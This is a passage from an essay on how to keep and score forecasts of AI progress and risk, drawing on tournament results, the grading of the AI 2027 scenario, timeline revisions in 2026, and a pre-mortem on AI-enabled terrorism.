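The best evidence on that point comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risks. An analyst's excellent log is therefore a good reason to trust their forecasts for the next six months, but little reason to trust their estimates of extinction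 risk.

### How experts and skilled forecasters have done on AI

The tournament's participants badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that result and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. If each of the four results is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the group averages earn Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

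Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. They also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The typical individual did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than the typical individual, but they did not clearly beat the extrapolation. A log should therefore include a column for the trend extrapolation.

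The institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 with 339 experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 of them, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and from Todd, who was on the panel.

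| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed, 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
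| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. That forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although hardly anyone had expected a solution so soon. Todd had given a 7% chance to a solution by the end of 2027, which scores a much worse 0.86. A forecast with a distant deadline can score well even when the expected timing was far off, so a log also needs forecasts with near deadlines.

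People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI and worried about its risks. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on research engineering and difficult mathematics, too high on software repairs (88% forecast, 81% actual), and too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62% forecast, 82% actual).

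The respondents did worse on consequences. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, no better than always answering 50%. The largest error was on the weapons rating, where many of them had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help.

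Forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that AI experts had given for milestones in an earlier survey and found six too early and six too late. The recent errors are a good reason to widen forecasts of capability upwards, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of catastrophe, because the same forecasters were less reliable about the consequences of capability.

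Forecasters can now get a cheap second opinion from AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a summer 2026 contest in which ten professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that it is still unclear whether AI forecasters do as well on conditional questions, which are what a scenario tree consists of.

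### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027* contained enough dated predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. In February they put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary analysis in July raised the figure to about 75%.

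The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The error about the leading company's lead matters more for the race pathway than any benchmark. The scenario predicted a lead of three to nine months, but the leading American companies were at most two months apart.

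The grade also depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in one version of the authors' model, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The authors had also overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. They later lowered that starting point, and according to a comment on the grading, this arguably made the grade too harsh.

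In October 2026, Todd, an outside grader, considered the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts available. By then its revenue prediction was much too low, because it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In February the authors used their grade to adjust the scenario's dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place in 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, their estimate was 2027 again.

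### What moved the forecasts of 2026

A single release can justify revising a forecast if the forecaster has recorded what she expected. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

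Steady growth towards her median would have reached about 7 hours by Opus 4.6's release. The model's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone did not contradict her forecast. Her revision still looks right, since METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring.

The largest revisions came in November, and product launches were not their main cause. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the AI Futures Project's 10 November update, every author thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

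Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment of research at Anthropic as the biggest single influence, though someone looking only at the dates might credit the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 the day before. METR had found that the yearly gain on an internal capability index rose from about 15 points to 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

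The inference is fragile because it relies on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused half, the factor would be 1.45. The surprise is also a reason for caution. If METR's report was ten times as likely under a true factor of at least 1.7 as under a lower one, the probability that the factor is at least 1.7 would rise only from 4% to 29%. Going higher requires deciding that the old model was wrong. The authors did conclude this, though they could not say with confidence where the error was. Their simpler calculations, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of that data also comes from Anthropic, so the calculations are not independent confirmations.

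Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of evidence accumulated over three months of debates and observations, above all AI's rapid advance in mathematics, along with METR's assessment and internal data from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that AI excels at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research depends on these more than mathematics does. A laboratory can benefit from a training method that works even if nobody understands why, whereas mathematicians want new concepts.

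On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Croxton cites AI speeding up research, which suggests the forecast rests on accumulated evidence more than on any one launch.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought these revisions went in the right direction but came late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their work was speeding up. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting. His complaint about lateness is partly fair, but companies have an interest in seeming to progress quickly, so independent confirmation should count for more than their own statements.

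A log can reveal this kind of lateness. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025. According to its *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast dates moved earlier again in August, and by much more in November. Three moves in the same direction can be chance, but a longer run would suggest that the forecaster reacts too little each time. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision already have reason to make it.

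### The case for a longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Forecasters with long timelines may expect fast progress on benchmarks but think that benchmarks measure progress towards full automation poorly. Epoch AI describes this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Someone like Erdil should therefore change his timeline very little after another launch with record scores, but a great deal if a model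 performs well on long, messy work.

The gap between the two men is also smaller than their medians suggest. Suppose a reader trusts them equally, so that each view starts with a weight of 50%, and takes Kokotajlo's figure as 60% and the other man's as 20%. If the explosion happens before 2029, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, and the weight on Kokotajlo's view rises to 75%. If it does not, the ratio is 40/80 = 0.5, and the weight falls to 33%, so neither outcome would refute either forecast.

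Erdil also made predictions for 2027, which can be tested sooner. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can do both and full automation still seems distant, his view gains credibility. If AI takes over research that year, his forecast will have been too slow, though he allowed for that possibility.

### A pathway stated so that it can fail

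Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) on 15 October. The paper studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the catastrophe pathway itself, describing how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur.

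Predictions of this form are easier to check after an attack than a general warning is. Investigators can compare the attack with what the authors wrote, and the authors cannot claim to have foreseen some other route. But predictions about how an attack happens can be proven wrong only if one occurs, so ten years without an attack would leave them unresolved.

For the same reason, no product release can settle any of the nine. A release can change the probability of those that depend on the type of model, how attackers obtain it or which safeguards they defeat, but it has little effect on those that depend on the attackers' motives or a government's response. An invented example is the prediction that the first attackers will use a model with openly published weights. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would make this somewhat more likely, because it gave everyone access to a strong hacking model.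 A new closed model with weak safeguards would make it less likely, even though that release might raise the risk of an attack.

Analysts can make such predictions more useful by attaching a precursor to each one. In the invented case, the precursor might be a police force or security company attributing a serious but non-catastrophic attack to an open-weight model by the end of 2027. That prediction can turn out wrong even if no catastrophe occurs.

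### Hindsight, vague wording and warnings that work

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to remember having expected it. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes. When students later believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The best remedy is a time-stamped entry that its author cannot alter. It should include the reasons as well as the probability, because people also reconstruct their reasons. Whoever grades the evidence behind an entry should do so before learning the outcome, where possible.

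Vague predictions can't be scored because they fit any outcome. Even a precise question can become impossible to score if the measure it relies on changes. The survey of 421 people asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and OpenAI then removed the category. Cotra's forecast depends on a METR test that is now almost too easy to measure the best models. The best remedy is to save the original definition, name a substitute measure in advance and state what would void the prediction.

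It also matters who judges the outcome. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised a LEAP question about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The panellists themselves will choose the best description at the end of 2030, so forecasters were predicting their colleagues' votes. The critic also thought that even the "slow" scenario came close to AGI, so all three options might be too fast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, handles judgement calls better because it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

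Warnings are hardest to score when they lead people to prevent the event. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders because it feared what attackers could do with such a model. If no large cyberattack follows, the warning may have been wrong or the defenders' repairs may have worked, and anyone whose prediction failed can claim that the event was prevented.

The best remedy is to write down two probabilities, one for each way people might respond, and to specify what separates the two responses. An analyst might give a large attack on water utilities a 12% chance if fewer than half of them install the relevant repairs within six months, and 5% if more than half do. Only one of the two forecasts will be scored, but the analyst can no longer invent a successful response afterwards. The utilities that did nothing provide a rough comparison. If attackers break into 9 of 100 unrepaired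 networks and 2 of 100 repaired ones, the danger was probably real and the repairs probably helped. The comparison will exaggerate the repairs' effect if the utilities that install them promptly also have better security in other ways.
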